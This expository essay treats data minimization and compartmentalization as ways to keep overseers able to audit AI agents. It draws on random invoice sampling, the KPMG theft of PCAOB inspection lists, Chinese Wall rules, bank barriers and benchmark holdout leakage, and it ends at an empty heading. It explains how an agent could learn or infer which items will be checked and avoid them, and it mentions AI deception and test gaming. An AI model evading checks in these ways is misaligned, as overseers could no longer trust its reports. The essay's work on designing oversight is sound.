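# Data minimization and compartmentalization as a way to keep human overseers able to check AI agents

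## What an overseer knows that an AI agent does not

An AI agent is a software system, usually built around a language model, that carries out a task in several steps by using tools, files or accounts. The overseer is the person or body responsible for checking the agent's work and reports. Data minimization means giving a system only the data that its stated task needs, and compartmentalization means dividing data between systems, sessions or projects so that none holds all of it. Both are familiar from privacy and security work, where they limit the damage from a leak. They may also help the overseer, because an agent with little data about how the overseer checks its work cannot easily tailor its reports to those checks.

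Take an agent that files 200 invoices in a month and reports that each one matches the order behind it. The overseer has no time to read 200 invoices, so she draws 20 at random, compares them with the orders herself, and tells the agent nothing about the draw. Suppose that 10 of the 200 reports are false and that these are scattered at random. Write C(n,k) for the number of ways to choose k items from n. She misses every false report only if all 20 of her picks fall among the 190 true ones, so the probability that she finds at least one is

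1 − C(190,20)/C(200,20) ≈ 0.66.

If the agent learns 10 of her 20 picks in advance and keeps its 10 false reports away from them, those reports are among the other 190 invoices, of which she will open only 10. Her chance of finding at least one falls to 1 − C(180,10)/C(190,10), or about 43%. If the agent learns and avoids all 20 picks, her chance is zero, although she still checks 20 invoices. To get back to 66% after 10 picks have leaked, she would need 19 picks that the agent has not learned, for a total of 29 checks.

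In the first case, but not the last, the overseer has an informational edge, meaning she knows something relevant to the agent's work that the agent does not. This edge is useful to the extent that it raises her auditing power, the probability that her checks detect an error or false report of a given size. The definition has to include size because the same 20 checks are much less likely to catch a single lie than widespread falsehood.

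| False reports among 200 | Agent has learned none of the 20 picks | Agent has learned 10 | Agent has learned all 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 5% | 0% |
| 10 | 66% | 43% | 0% |
| 20 | 89% | 68% | 0% |

The economics of delegation mostly deals with the opposite information asymmetry, in which the agent has better or different information than the principal, the person it acts for. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) applies this theory, together with the common law of agency, to AI systems. The asymmetry can exist before any work starts. A job candidate knows more about her own competence than the employer does, and the buyer of a general-purpose AI assistant may be unable to tell in advance whether it can handle a specialized business task. The asymmetry can also persist afterwards, when the employer struggles to establish whether the employee did the job well. Monitoring reduces it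 but doesn't eliminate it, because people often hire an agent for skills they lack, and an AI agent may also work at a speed and scale that no person can follow.

In the invoice example, the agent still has far more information than the overseer about how it handled invoice 143. But she knows that invoice 143 is on her list, and that is enough to make a false report about it risky. A human clerk who fears dismissal may stay honest on all 200 invoices because 20 of them will be checked. Kolt doubts that penalties would deter AI agents in the same way, since agents do not by default value money or personal freedom. If that is right, an overseer of AI agents has to rely more on catching false reports and less on deterring them.

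The common law requires an agent to tell the principal anything it knows that she would wish to hear, but Kolt points out that researchers cannot yet settle what an AI agent knows in that sense. For an audit, it is enough to say that an agent knows whatever it can retrieve or work out from its training, its instructions, its memory, and the files and accounts it can open.

### Secret checks and private facts

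An overseer's informational edge over an agent takes two forms, secret checks and private facts. A secret check is a test whose target, timing or correct answer the agent cannot see. The overseer's random draw is a secret check because the agent cannot see which target was drawn. A private fact is something the overseer knows about the world and the agent does not, which lets her see a mistake that the agent cannot.

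Keeping secret which items will be checked helps mainly against false reports. An agent that misreads a smudged figure on an invoice will misread it whether or not that invoice is due to be checked, so an announced check would catch as many honest mistakes as a secret one, provided the agent takes no extra care over the announced items. But an agent can choose where to make a false report, so it can avoid the items it knows will be checked. It can do this without anything like a human plan to cheat. If training has rewarded it for passing checks, it may work carefully where checks tend to fall and carelessly elsewhere.

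An overseer can catch an agent's honest mistakes by using facts the agent doesn't have. For example, an overseer might happen to see a lorry deliver 80 crates to a warehouse when the order and the invoice both list 100. The agent has only those two documents, so it sincerely reports a match and has no way to tell that the payment is wrong. The overseer can tell at once because she saw the delivery.

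Kolt makes a similar distinction. Problems with human agents typically come from their motivation, while problems with AI agents often come from a lack of competence, as when a customer-service agent misstates a company's policies because the situation is unfamiliar. That would make private facts the more useful of the two forms for much everyday work. But Kolt also notes that AI agents can already deceive people, including by strategically withholding information, so an overseer can't assume that every wrong report is an honest mistake.

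Withholding facts from an agent can cause errors, while keeping checks secret does not. The agent would have got the crates right if it had had the delivery note, so withholding the note caused the mistake that the overseer then caught. If 8 of the 200 deliveries came up short, an agent without delivery notes will probably get all 8 wrong, and the overseer will notice only those she happens to know about. Counting the errors she finds would make this look like good oversight, but the company would be better off if the agent made fewer errors.

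An overseer can withhold some facts with little or no effect on the agent's work. For example, an agent matching invoices to orders can't use the bank's month-end statement, which arrives after the work is done, but the overseer can compare it with the agent's totals. The facts to reserve are those that only corroborate the result, because withholding an input to the task makes the agent worse at its job.

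Catching an agent's error can depend on what the checker knows. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a study for the research institute Data & Society, describes fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests coding agents on ordinary research tasks. One task gave an agent data on fruit flies exposed to a small light and asked it to compare their speed with the light on and off. The laboratory's norm is to compute an average for each fly and then average across the flies, but the agent used a single heavily labelled fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the group's mean speed, so the final numbers fell within the test's tolerance and the agent passed. The researchers found that the result was, in their words, "numerically right but methodologically wrong" only when they went through the agent's procedure.

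The researchers found this fault because they knew how the work should be done and had a record of how the agent did it. Checking the agent's answer against the correct one would not have exposed the fault, because the two matched.

The same team argued over how much of that knowledge to put into the agent's instructions. A minimal prompt stated the goal, the data and the output wanted. A maximal prompt added intermediate steps, file conventions and helper functions. The project's supervisor worried that a maximal prompt could "smuggle a solution" into the test, so that success would show little about the agent. With a minimal prompt, the agent had to supply the method itself, which made its assumptions, including wrong ones, easier to see. In one small experiment the agent did "a little worse" on the minimal prompt, while the maximal prompt used more tokens (the units of text by which providers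 charge) and so cost more. One informal trial can't establish the size of the effect, but its direction is what one would expect if the overseer's clearer view comes partly from leaving the agent less well informed.

### What better reasoning can and cannot supply

One worry is that a sufficiently capable agent could erase this edge by thinking harder. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, calls an agent epistemically efficient, relative to a person and within a domain, if that person cannot predict the direction of the errors in its estimates. For example, a superintelligence may not know the number of hydrogen atoms in a star, but a person should not expect to be able to say in advance that its estimate will be 10% too high. The superintelligence could follow any reasoning that led the person to that conclusion, and would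 already have corrected its estimate. *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, an online text published with the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, states the idea more loosely: "what flaws you see yourself, it may also see".

The argument is sound as far as it goes, but it concerns lines of thought. It doesn't cover evidence that only one side holds. Go back to the crates. Suppose this supplier ships 80 crates in place of 100 three times in ten, and nothing in the agent's files distinguishes one delivery from the next. The best estimate it can make is

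0.3 × 80 + 0.7 × 100 = 94.

The agent's estimate of 94 crates is 14 too high in three deliveries out of ten and 6 too low in the other seven, so the errors cancel over many deliveries. Someone with only the same files cannot tell whether it is too high or too low this time. The overseer counted 80 crates, so she knows it is 14 too high. Because she can predict the agent's error, the agent is not efficient relative to her on this delivery, even though its reasoning was faultless. A more intelligent agent would not be either, unless it also found a trace of the missing crates.

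The overseer has an advantage only where she has evidence the agent lacks. If she had only felt that 94 sounded high, she would be relying on her judgement over the agent's, and if the agent is the better judge, she should expect it to be right more often than she is.

Arbital explains efficiency by analogy with financial markets, where anyone who believes they can reliably predict 10% monthly moves in the share prices of large American companies is mistaken. The strong form of the efficient market hypothesis goes further and holds that prices reflect all information, including what only insiders have. If that were true, a director could make no money by trading on her company's unpublished results. *Efficient Capital Markets*, Fama's 1991 review of the evidence, calls the extreme version of market efficiency "surely false" because gathering information and trading on it both cost money.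 It also reports that corporate insiders have private information that prices do not fully reflect, though it finds the evidence on professional fund managers murky. A market pools the reasoning of many well-paid people but can still lack information that a director has not disclosed. The belief that a capable enough AI agent leaves its overseer with no advantage is wrong for a similar reason, since the agent can lack information that the overseer has not shared with it.

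Fama prefers a weaker version, in which prices reflect information up to the point where the profit from acting on it no longer exceeds the cost of getting and using it. This version is less reassuring when applied to agents, because the overseer's private fact stays private only while it is hard to obtain. If she mentioned the 80 crates in an email and the agent can search her inbox, it can find the number with one query. The same goes for her list of 20 invoices. If she drew them properly at random, the agent can't work out which ones she chose by reasoning, but it doesn't need to if it can open the spreadsheet that lists them.

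In a comment on the Arbital entry, the AI researcher Paul Christiano raises a fair objection to building anything on efficiency. He writes that most discussion concerns systems that are smarter than people in some ways, and that neither the safety problem nor the economic value of AI changes in kind when a system becomes smarter in every way. The only change he grants is that it becomes harder for humans to do anything useful. That concession is minor for most arguments about AI but central for oversight, because checking an agent's work is one of the useful things humans might lose the ability to do. Until a system is smarter in every way, an overseer has her judgement as well as her private information. After that, she would have only the information, and it would matter much more whether anyone had protected it.

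### The agent's memory and the overseer's records

Limiting what an agent knows is different from keeping less data altogether. The agent's memory is the data it can read while it works, and the overseer's records are the data she can read when she checks the agent, though both may sit in the same folder. Her records consist of logs of the agent's actions, earlier versions of files, and the results of past audits.

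Deleting an agent's record of past corrections can help protect an audit. If an overseer checks a sample of invoices each month and sends back corrections, an agent that keeps them accumulates a list of invoices she opened, with up to 240 examples after a year. People drift into habits, such as always opening the largest invoices or any from a new supplier, and 240 examples are plenty for the agent to find such a habit and predict what she will check next. The list would not help it predict her choices if she picked invoices at random.

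Cutting records of what the agent did does harm. Kolt argues that without a detailed record of problematic conduct, a principal cannot take remedial action, let alone prevent a recurrence. Kolt also sees an advantage over human agents in that developers can design AI agents to produce such records automatically. In the fruit-fly case, a laboratory that had kept only the output file would have approved the agent's work. Passi and Singh want organizations to adopt an agent only if they have access to logs and clear obligations to retain data. They consider the agent's own later explanation of its steps a poor substitute, because such explanations are often incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect.

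A full log can also be too long for an overseer to use. Passi and Singh cite a study in which Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, had to find the two birthplaces of American presidents that lie farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to name two cities. An overseer needs records that she can search and read in the time she has, which calls for organizing them better rather than deleting them.

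Memory and records differ in who can read them. A log that the agent can open is part of its memory, whatever the log is called. If the agent's memory file is the only trace of what it was acting on, wiping the file destroys evidence, so the overseer should first save a copy where the agent can't reach it.

### What an overseer can limit

An overseer can restrict three things. The first is the agent's memory, a practical question now that companies sell assistants that remember their users. The second is account access, meaning the mailboxes, drives and services that the agent can open with her credentials. Passi and Singh include limits on tool use and data access under control, one of their four components of effective oversight, and give examples such as restricting an agent to certain directories or cutting it off from external services. The third is cross-context data, which comes from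 one part of a person's life or work and turns up in another. For example, an agent that files invoices and also books the overseer's travel can tell that she will be abroad in the last week of the month, when nobody will open anything it files.

Each of these may be something the agent needs, but it can also expose a secret check. The monthly corrections are the clearest case, because they teach the agent to stop making the same mistake but also show it where the overseer looked. She can sometimes correct the agent while revealing less, for instance by telling it to ask for delivery notes from a certain supplier without saying which invoice prompted the instruction. The agent can still guess that she has been looking at that supplier.

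## Leaked inspection lists and information barriers in finance

In a documented case from accounting, an overseer lost its informational edge without noticing. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the work of firms that audit US public companies. It selects some of a firm's audits, reads the workpapers in which the auditors recorded their tests and conclusions, and interviews the people who did the work. It keeps its selection method confidential, and it does not disclose its selections until it notifies the firm. Between 2015 and 2017, senior staff at the accounting firm KPMG obtained both. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, investigated, and KPMG admitted the facts in the SEC's *In the Matter of KPMG LLP* (2019).

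### The KPMG leak

In September 2014 the PCAOB reported that it had found deficiencies in 23 of the 50 KPMG audits it inspected in its 2013 round, or 46%, up from 34% a year earlier. KPMG made better inspection results a priority and recruited a PCAOB associate director who had worked on inspections of the firm. Before he left the PCAOB in April 2015, he copied the list of KPMG audits due for inspection that year, the focus areas for each inspection, and the PCAOB's criteria for choosing audits. Soon after he joined KPMG, his superiors there asked for the list and he gave it to them.

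KPMG got the 2015 list too late to alter much, because it had already locked all but two of the files against editing. Nobody appears to have changed any workpapers. The staff instead used the list to prepare for questions. They had the new recruit explain to some of the partners in charge why the PCAOB had picked their audits, so that the partners could shape their answers to the inspectors' concerns.

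In March 2016 a PCAOB inspections leader, angry at missing a promotion, phoned a former colleague who now worked at KPMG and read out the names of 13 KPMG clients on the inspection list. This time the audit files were still open, because professional standards gave the auditors 45 days after issuing their reports to assemble the final file. Staff from KPMG's national office went through the workpapers for seven banks on the list and proposed revisions for the audit teams to make. To hide the reason for the review, one partner described it as routine work on 35 banks.

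By February 2017 KPMG had a list of 47 audits and the focus areas for the banks on it. These audits were still under way, so the firm had far more room to improve the workpapers. One senior partner called the information "too good not to use". When the partner in charge of one audit received a warning, she suspected that the firm had confidential PCAOB information. The concern reached KPMG's management, which told the PCAOB and began an investigation before anyone had changed the relevant workpapers.

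The 2016 revisions improved KPMG's inspection results. KPMG had often been criticized for how it audited the allowance that banks set aside for loan losses, but that year's results included no comments on the general allowance. The PCAOB singled out two of the revised bank audits as so good that it wanted to understand why. After it learned of the leak, it inspected KPMG's audits of ten other banks as replacements and found deficiencies in the audit of the allowance at six of them.

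Suppose the PCAOB had inspected all seven banks whose files KPMG reviewed, so that it found faults in none of these seven and in six of the ten replacements. If the leak had made no difference, the chance that all six faulty audits would fall among the ten is

C(10,6)/C(17,6) ≈ 0.017.

So luck is unlikely to explain the difference. But the comparison is rough, because inspectors who knew about the leak may have looked harder at the replacements.

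The PCAOB's targets were no longer secret, but its inspectors knew as much about auditing as before and could read the same kinds of files. That is why they found faults as soon as they turned to banks that KPMG had not expected. Until KPMG reported the leak, though, the PCAOB had no reason to suspect a problem, because auditors who knew which work to fix could get the same clean result as auditors whose work was good. One KPMG partner worried that if the firm failed to get the next list, the deficiencies would come back and be hard to explain.

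The harm from the leak depended on its timing. If a list arrived during the 45 days before KPMG locked its files, the firm could revise them. If it arrived later, the firm could still coach its staff. KPMG has since shortened the period to two business days. An overseer of an AI agent can go further by saving a copy of the agent's work before deciding what to check. If the agent then learns what will be checked, it can still prepare a better explanation, but it can't change the saved copy.

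An inspection list is useful for one round, but the selection criteria also help predict the next. KPMG had hired a consultant in April 2015 to forecast which audits the PCAOB would inspect in 2016, and the former PCAOB official supplied the confidential criteria for the consultant's model.

In June 2019 KPMG agreed to pay $50 million in a settlement that covered both its use of leaked inspection data and cheating on its internal training exams, according to the SEC's *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data* (2019). In 2018 an SEC enforcement director had described the inspection leak as "literally stealing the exam", in the SEC's *Six Accountants Charged with Using Leaked Confidential PCAOB Data*. In the training exams, auditors had sent each other the answers. Some had also lowered the pass mark by editing the exam's web link, and at times passed with fewer than a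 quarter of the questions right. The pass mark was not secret, so unlike the inspection list, it needed protection from editing rather than from disclosure.

### Surprise and random selection

Auditors also use surprise when checking companies. The fraud standard that applied to US audits before 2010, now in the PCAOB's archive, lists examples such as counting cash without warning and observing inventory on unexpected dates or at unexpected locations. A company that knows the auditors will visit one warehouse on 30 June can move goods there the day before. The standard also lists methods that rely on private information, such as telephoning major customers and suppliers or comparing profit margins at each location with the auditors' own expectations.

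The PCAOB's own selections were less surprising. It chose mainly by risk, using factors such as a company's industry and size, the firm's past inspection results and the record of the partner in charge. The firm knows most of these facts about its own clients. Soon after the leak became public, PCAOB board member Jeanette Franzel said in a speech reported by the trade magazine CFO that adding random selections would make it harder for firms to predict inspections and so to game them. The magazine wrote at the time that there was no evidence firms could make such predictions. The SEC's later account of the consultant shows that at least one firm had tried, but not how well the model worked.

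The Center for Audit Quality's *Guide to PCAOB Inspections* (2021) reports that, among the firms the PCAOB inspects every year, random selections rose from 15% of 337 audits in 2018 to 22% of 366 in 2019, while risk-based selections fell from 85% to 71%. The remaining 7% in 2019 went to a team that looked at particular topics across several firms. The PCAOB also planned to examine parts of audits that it had usually skipped, since a firm can predict which parts of an audit inspectors will examine as well as which audits they will select.

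Inspecting the riskiest audits finds more deficient ones than inspecting at random, as long as the firm can't predict which audits will be selected. Suppose a firm has 100 audits and inspectors rate 20 of them as high-risk. Of those 20, 8 are deficient, as are 8 of the other 80. Inspecting the 20 high-risk audits finds 8 deficient ones, while inspecting a random 20 from all 100 finds 3.2 on average. If the firm works out the selection rule and fixes every deficiency in the high-risk audits before the inspectors arrive, inspecting by risk finds nothing, because the inspectors never open the other 80. A random 20 would still include 1.6 deficient audits on average.

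When audits are selected at random, a firm can't use past lists or stolen criteria to predict which ones will be inspected. Random selection also produces an estimate that holds for the whole firm, because every audit has the same chance of being selected. The Center for Audit Quality points out that results from risk-based selections don't represent a firm's work in general. Franzel added that a reliable overall rate would help the PCAOB judge whether its risk analysis was any good.

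But a random list is as easy to steal as any other. Random selection would have defeated the consultant's model in 2015 but would not have protected against the telephone call in 2016. An overseer who draws at random can still take risk into account by making a suspicious invoice several times more likely to come up than an ordinary one, as long as every invoice has some chance.

### The Chinese Wall rule

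Keeping a list secret is harder when the same organization works for both sides. A financial firm may advise two competitors, and each expects the firm to keep its plans from the other. Firms usually handle this with a form of compartmentalization that the industry calls a Chinese wall, an ethical wall or an information barrier. Brewer and Nash's 1989 paper *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* turned the practice into a mathematical rule that a computer could enforce.

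Each file o has two labels. Y(o) is the company that the file concerns, and X(o) is that company's conflict-of-interest class, meaning the group of competitors to which it belongs. The computer also keeps a history, N(s,o), which is true if person s has ever opened file o. A person s may open a file r if and only if every file c for which N(s,c) is true satisfies

X(c) ≠ X(r) or Y(c) = Y(r).

A user may open a file only if every file she has already opened concerns either the same company or a company in a different class. The computer records each file she opens, and this history starts empty, so her first request always succeeds. Under this rule, nobody can read the files of two companies in the same class.

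A further rule covers writing. A person may write to file b only if she is allowed to open it and has opened no file a for which

Y(a) ≠ Y(b) and Y(a) ≠ Y₀,

where Y₀ marks sanitized data, which the firm has disguised so that nobody can tell which company it came from. Brewer and Nash assume that such disguise works and leave the problem of inference aside.

Suppose a firm advises Oil Company A, its competitor Oil Company B, and Bank A, and a new analyst makes these requests in order.

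| Request | What the computer finds in her history | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|
| Read a file on Oil Company A | Nothing | Yes |
| Read a file on Bank A | A company in a different class | Yes |
| Read a file on Oil Company B | A competitor, Oil Company A | No |
| Read another file on Oil Company A | The same company | Yes |
| Write a note in Bank A's file | Undisguised data from Oil Company A | No |

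The analyst may not write in Bank A's file because a colleague might work for both Oil Company B and Bank A. If she could copy Oil Company A's plans into the bank's file, the colleague could read them there without opening a file on Oil Company A.

Under the older military approach, a person's clearance and need to know determine which files she may open. Brewer and Nash make access depend on what she has read before. If the colleague who handles Oil Company B falls ill and a manager asks her to take over, only the record of what she has read can show that she must not. The rule also means that a firm advising five competing car makers needs at least five analysts.

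The writing rule is more restrictive still. Once the analyst has read files on both Oil Company A and Bank A, she may write in neither, because information from one could leak into the other. Kessler (1992), in *On the Chinese Wall Model*, objected that people could write only early in the system's life, and proposed a conflict relation that changes over time and builds extra walls to block indirect leaks. There is also some doubt about the mathematics. *Chinese Wall Security Policy Model*, a later book chapter that generalizes the idea, refers to a major flaw in the original proof, which Lin identified in 1989.

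An overseer could adapt the reading rule by putting an agent's working files and her list of planned checks in the same conflict class. An agent that had opened a working file, such as an invoice, could then never open the list. But the computer's history covers only what is opened on that computer, and people leaked the PCAOB's secrets through a personal hard drive and by telephone.

### Evidence on barriers inside banks

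Banks that both lend to companies and trade their shares have to maintain information barriers. A lender may hear of a takeover weeks before the market does. EU law forbids the bank to trade on that knowledge but lets it continue trading the borrower's shares if its internal arrangements keep the knowledge from its traders. In the United States, SEC staff have described such arrangements as a mix of policies, physical separation and reviews of trades.

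In *Know Your Customer*, a working paper revised in July 2026, Haselmann, Leuz and Schreiber (2023) tested whether banks' information barriers work in Germany. They matched the central bank's register of loans to trading records that banks filed with the financial supervisor from 2012 to 2017. Their sample covers 618 listed companies and about 168 million trades around 39,994 corporate events, such as profit warnings and mergers.

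A bank trading at random would trade in the right direction both before and after an event 25% of the time, and the banks as a whole did so 25.7% of the time. But when a bank had a lending relationship with the company, it was 6.2 percentage points more likely to do so around unscheduled events that moved the share price by more than 2%. For each relationship, a bank earned roughly €400,000 more per quarter from trading in the borrower's shares than from trading in other shares. The average lender in the sample had 11 such relationships, so this comes to about €4.4 million a quarter.

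Haselmann and colleagues found two reasons to doubt that the banks traded well simply because they understood the companies they lent to. First, the banks traded well around a company's events only while the loan relationship lasted, and expertise should not vanish when a loan ends. Second, when news about a company they did not lend to also involved one of their borrowers, the banks were about 20 percentage points more likely to trade that company's shares in the right direction. They had no such success with the same company's other news.

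Traders and lenders may talk to each other privately, but the law also creates a possible route through the wall. Bank regulators require a central risk department to see both the loans and the trades, so this department sits above the wall. Suppose it learns from the lending side that a borrower is about to announce good news, while the trading desk is betting on a fall. If it lowers the limit on the traders' position, they have reason to suspect that something is coming, even if it tells them nothing. Consistent with this, banks tended to close such positions before the news. The study can't separate this route from private conversations, because nobody outside the banks can observe either one directly.

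Relationship banks also built their profitable positions through many small trades, and the effect disappeared for events that moved the price by more than 10%, which are the most likely to attract the supervisor's attention. A bank acting within the rules would have little reason to trade a company's shares differently once it started lending to the company. Separating traders from the rest of the bank doesn't seem to have solved the problem either. A German law required banks with very large trading operations to put them into separate subsidiaries by July 2016, but the law kept risk management central and allowed many exceptions. The signs of informed trading were similar before and after the separation.

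By contrast, Griffin, Shu and Topaloglu (2012), in *Examining the Dark Side of Financial Markets*, found little evidence that investment banks' clients profit from the banks' inside knowledge of takeovers, share offerings and lending. They used trading data at the level of individual brokers, and concluded that institutional investors are reluctant to use inside information in ways that others could trace.

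The two results can both be right. Griffin and colleagues mainly studied what clients did, while the German study covered banks that traded for themselves and had knowledge from their own loans. The small trades in Germany also fit with a reluctance to leave traces. The German data are better suited to finding a leak because they identify each bank's trades and loans directly, but they come from a single country, where companies have unusually close ties to their main banks.

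Leaks can also cross from one bank to another. In *Strategic Communication among Banks*, Bittner, Fecht and colleagues (2024) used supervisory data to study takeovers. Banks with close ties to the target company's adviser traded profitably in the target's shares before the announcement, but banks with close ties to the buyer's adviser did not. This trading was associated with a higher price for the target's shareholders, whom the target's adviser represents. Bittner and colleagues infer that advisers pass on information when it helps their client. If so, stricter barriers inside each bank would not stop these leaks, because the advisers are sharing the information deliberately.

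None of these studies compares banks that have information barriers with similar banks that have none. They show that information can leak through the barriers, but not how much more would leak without them.

### From people to AI agents

The people in these cases had careers to protect or advance. The PCAOB employee who made the telephone call in 2016 resented his employer, and the SEC alleged that he was looking for a job at KPMG. The banks had reason to fear their supervisor, and a KPMG partner's suspicion brought the leak to light. An AI agent has no career, and Kolt's doubt that penalties would deter it applies here too. An overseer also cannot count on an agent to tell her if it comes across her list of checks. She can, however, copy the PCAOB's ten replacement inspections. If the agent did well on the items she had planned to check, she can select more without notice and see whether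 its work on those is as good.

A wall around an AI agent can be stronger in one respect than a wall around a person, because the agent's operator can start each job with an empty memory. The official who moved to KPMG would have remembered much about its inspections even if he had taken no files. But this advantage depends on keeping the agent's memories separate. Brewer and Nash insist that their rule apply to the human user and not to each program she runs, since otherwise she could open Oil Company A's files in one program and Oil Company B's in another. For the same reason, ten sessions of an agent that share a memory file should count as one person under the rule, whereas sessions with a separate memory for each project could count as several.

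Two copies of a model that start with empty memories are still not independent, because both may have had the same training and may reason alike. If an overseer asks a second copy of the agent to pick the 20 most suspicious-looking invoices, the copy doing the work could ask itself the same question and arrive at much the same 20 without any message passing between them. A properly random draw avoids this. The second copy is also a weak source of private facts unless the overseer gives it evidence that the first lacks, because both are likely to misread a smudged figure in the same way.

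In a system where one agent coordinates the work of others, the coordinator can play the same role as the risk department. Suppose the coordinator can read the overseer's inspection list, but the agent that files the invoices can't. If the coordinator tells that agent to take particular care over invoice 143, it reveals a check without quoting the list. The overseer therefore has to keep her list from the coordinator as well as from the filing agent.

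## Hidden benchmark answers and how repeated use gives them away

A holdout is a set of test items whose answers an evaluator hides from the system being tested. Benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing AI models, depend on holdouts. Researchers have measured the loss of this kind of secret better than any other because they can retest the same model on fresh items. If a model scores 80% on the old items and 65% on new ones of equal difficulty, the old test overstates its ability by 15 percentage points.

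The answers in a holdout can stop being secret in two ways. They can enter the model's training data, for instance because someone posted them on a website that the developer later copied. The evaluator can also reveal them gradually by reporting a score after each attempt. This second way doesn't require a leak, unlike the KPMG case, in which someone inside the PCAOB leaked the inspection list.

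### How scores reveal answers

Suppose a test has 1,000 yes/no questions whose correct answers were chosen by coin toss. The answers follow no pattern, so no method can be expected to beat 50% on new questions of the same kind. Someone who hasn't read the questions submits 1,000 random guesses and receives a score. The number correct typically differs from 500 by about 13, so she might get 487 or 513 right. If the score is below 500, she swaps every yes and no, which turns 487 into 513.

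She does this with 100 random lists and then answers each question by a majority vote among them. Each list is only slightly better than chance, but the lists' errors mostly cancel while their small advantages add up. With k lists and n questions, the combined list should score about

Φ(√(2k/πn)),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. With 1,000 questions, that is 60% after 100 scores and 69% after 400.

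| Scores received | Apparent accuracy, 1,000 questions | Apparent accuracy, 10,000 questions | Accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60% | 53% | 50% |
| 400 | 69% | 56% | 50% |
| 1,600 | 84% | 63% | 50% |

*Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014) applies the same trick to numerical measurements instead of yes/no answers. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a version that discards the low-scoring lists instead of swapping their answers. This version uses only half of the scores, so it would reach only about 57% and 64% on the 1,000 questions.

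How much the scores reveal depends on the ratio of scores to questions, so small tests reveal their answers fastest. Suppose an overseer repeatedly tests an agent on the same 50 invoices, half of which contain errors, and reports the exact score each time. After 20 scores, the agent could classify about 69% of the invoices correctly without reading any of them.

### Why honest analysts overfit

An analyst can do the same thing without meaning to cheat. She tries a change to her spam filter, checks the score on the holdout, and keeps the change if the score goes up. Some of the changes she keeps are real improvements, but others only happen to suit those particular emails, a problem statisticians call overfitting.

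In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated a careful analyst. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label. The analyst looked for attributes that correlated with the label in the training data, and kept only those that showed the same correlation in the holdout. She then built a classifier from the 500 strongest and tested it on the same holdout. It appeared to be over 63% accurate, although no classifier could truly beat 50% because the labels were random. Cross-validation, which rotates the part of the data used for testing, would not have solved the problem.

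The trouble comes from choosing new rules in the light of earlier scores. If the analyst had written down all k rules before seeing any score, the chance that at least one score would be wrong by more than ε is at most

2k × exp(−2ε²n).

For 1,000 test items, this means 100 scores would all be within 6.4 percentage points of the truth with 95% probability, and 400 scores within 7.0 points, so testing four times as many rules makes little difference. But a rule built from earlier scores, like the guesser's majority vote, is off by about 10 points after 100 scores and 19 points after 400.

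Real competitions don't always go this badly. Kaggle, a company that runs machine-learning competitions, used one part of its test data for the public leaderboard and another for the final ranking. Dwork and colleagues write that comparing the two rankings frequently reveals significant overfitting. But Blum and Hardt found little overfitting in a contest to predict the quality of photographs, where 200 teams made 1,785 usable submissions, about nine each, and 3,600 items determined the public scores. On a yes/no test with 3,600 items, even the coin-toss guesser would gain less than 2 percentage points from nine scores.

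### Noise, coarse scores and query limits

An evaluator can slow the leak of hidden answers by adding random noise to each score. The coin-toss guesser needs to know whether a list has 513 right answers or 487. If the reported number is typically off by 30, she will often misjudge which lists to swap, and after 400 scores she will have about 59% of the answers right instead of 69%. The evaluator can still tell a filter that gets 600 right from one that gets 750.

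Dwork and colleagues worked out how much adding noise to scores helps. With exact scores, the number of adaptive questions that a holdout can be used to answer reliably grows at most in proportion to its size. With suitable noise, it grows roughly with the square of the size, so ten times as many test items support about a hundred times as many questions. Exponentially many questions are possible in principle, but the method needs an impractical amount of computing. Other researchers have shown that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no fast method can do much better than the square.

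The evaluator can do even better by speaking up only when something is wrong. The 2015 paper by Dwork and colleagues proposes a procedure for this called Thresholdout.

1. The analyst submits a rule, and the procedure computes its accuracy on the training data and on the holdout.
2. If the two figures are close, the procedure returns the training figure. The analyst could have computed this herself, so she learns only that the rule passed.
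3. If they are far apart, the procedure returns the holdout figure with noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. Once the budget runs out, the procedure stops answering.

The number of questions can then grow exponentially with the size of the holdout, provided that the number of rules that overfit grows more slowly than the square of that size. In the simulation with random labels, Thresholdout prevented the overfitting. In a second simulation, where 20 attributes carried real information, the analyst still found a good classifier. Thresholdout made the reported accuracy less precise, so it could be off by up to 4 points. The theorem doesn't cover these simulations, because Dwork and colleagues used less noise and a lower threshold than their proof requires.

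Blum and Hardt designed a simpler rule for leaderboards, called the Ladder. It reports a participant's new score only if that score beats their previous best by a clear margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. The guesser then learns nothing from most of her lists. Even without the margin, only about 5 of 100 random lists would set a new record, and only about 7 of 400.

For k submissions and n test items, the Ladder's error is at most about (log k / n)^(1/3), up to a constant factor. If a leaderboard reports nearly exact scores instead, a deliberate attack can produce an error that grows as √(k/n). Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 therefore multiplies the potential error by 10 with nearly exact scores but raises the Ladder's error limit by only about 26%. No leaderboard can guarantee an error smaller than about √(log k / n), because even prediction rules fixed in advance sometimes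 score misleadingly well by chance.

Rounding helps only if it is coarse. On a test of 1,000 items, a leaderboard would have to round scores to steps of about 3 percentage points to hide the difference between 513 and 487, but Kaggle rounded to five decimal places at the time. Kaggle relied mainly on limiting how often each team could submit. But such limits, like the Ladder, assume that each participant has one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of test items the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. If ten agents pooled their scores, the benchmark would need ten times as many hidden items to keep the same guarantee.

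The least detailed score is a pass or fail, and it is easy to calculate how much repeated use can weaken a test that reports only this. Suppose that any worthless method has at most a one-in-a-million chance of passing a test by luck. Ten pass/fail answers can form at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different sequences, so a worthless method chosen using those answers has at most a 1,024-in-a-million chance of passing, or about 0.1%. An overseer can use the same calculation to decide how much feedback a hidden test can give while remaining reliable.

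### Answers in the training data

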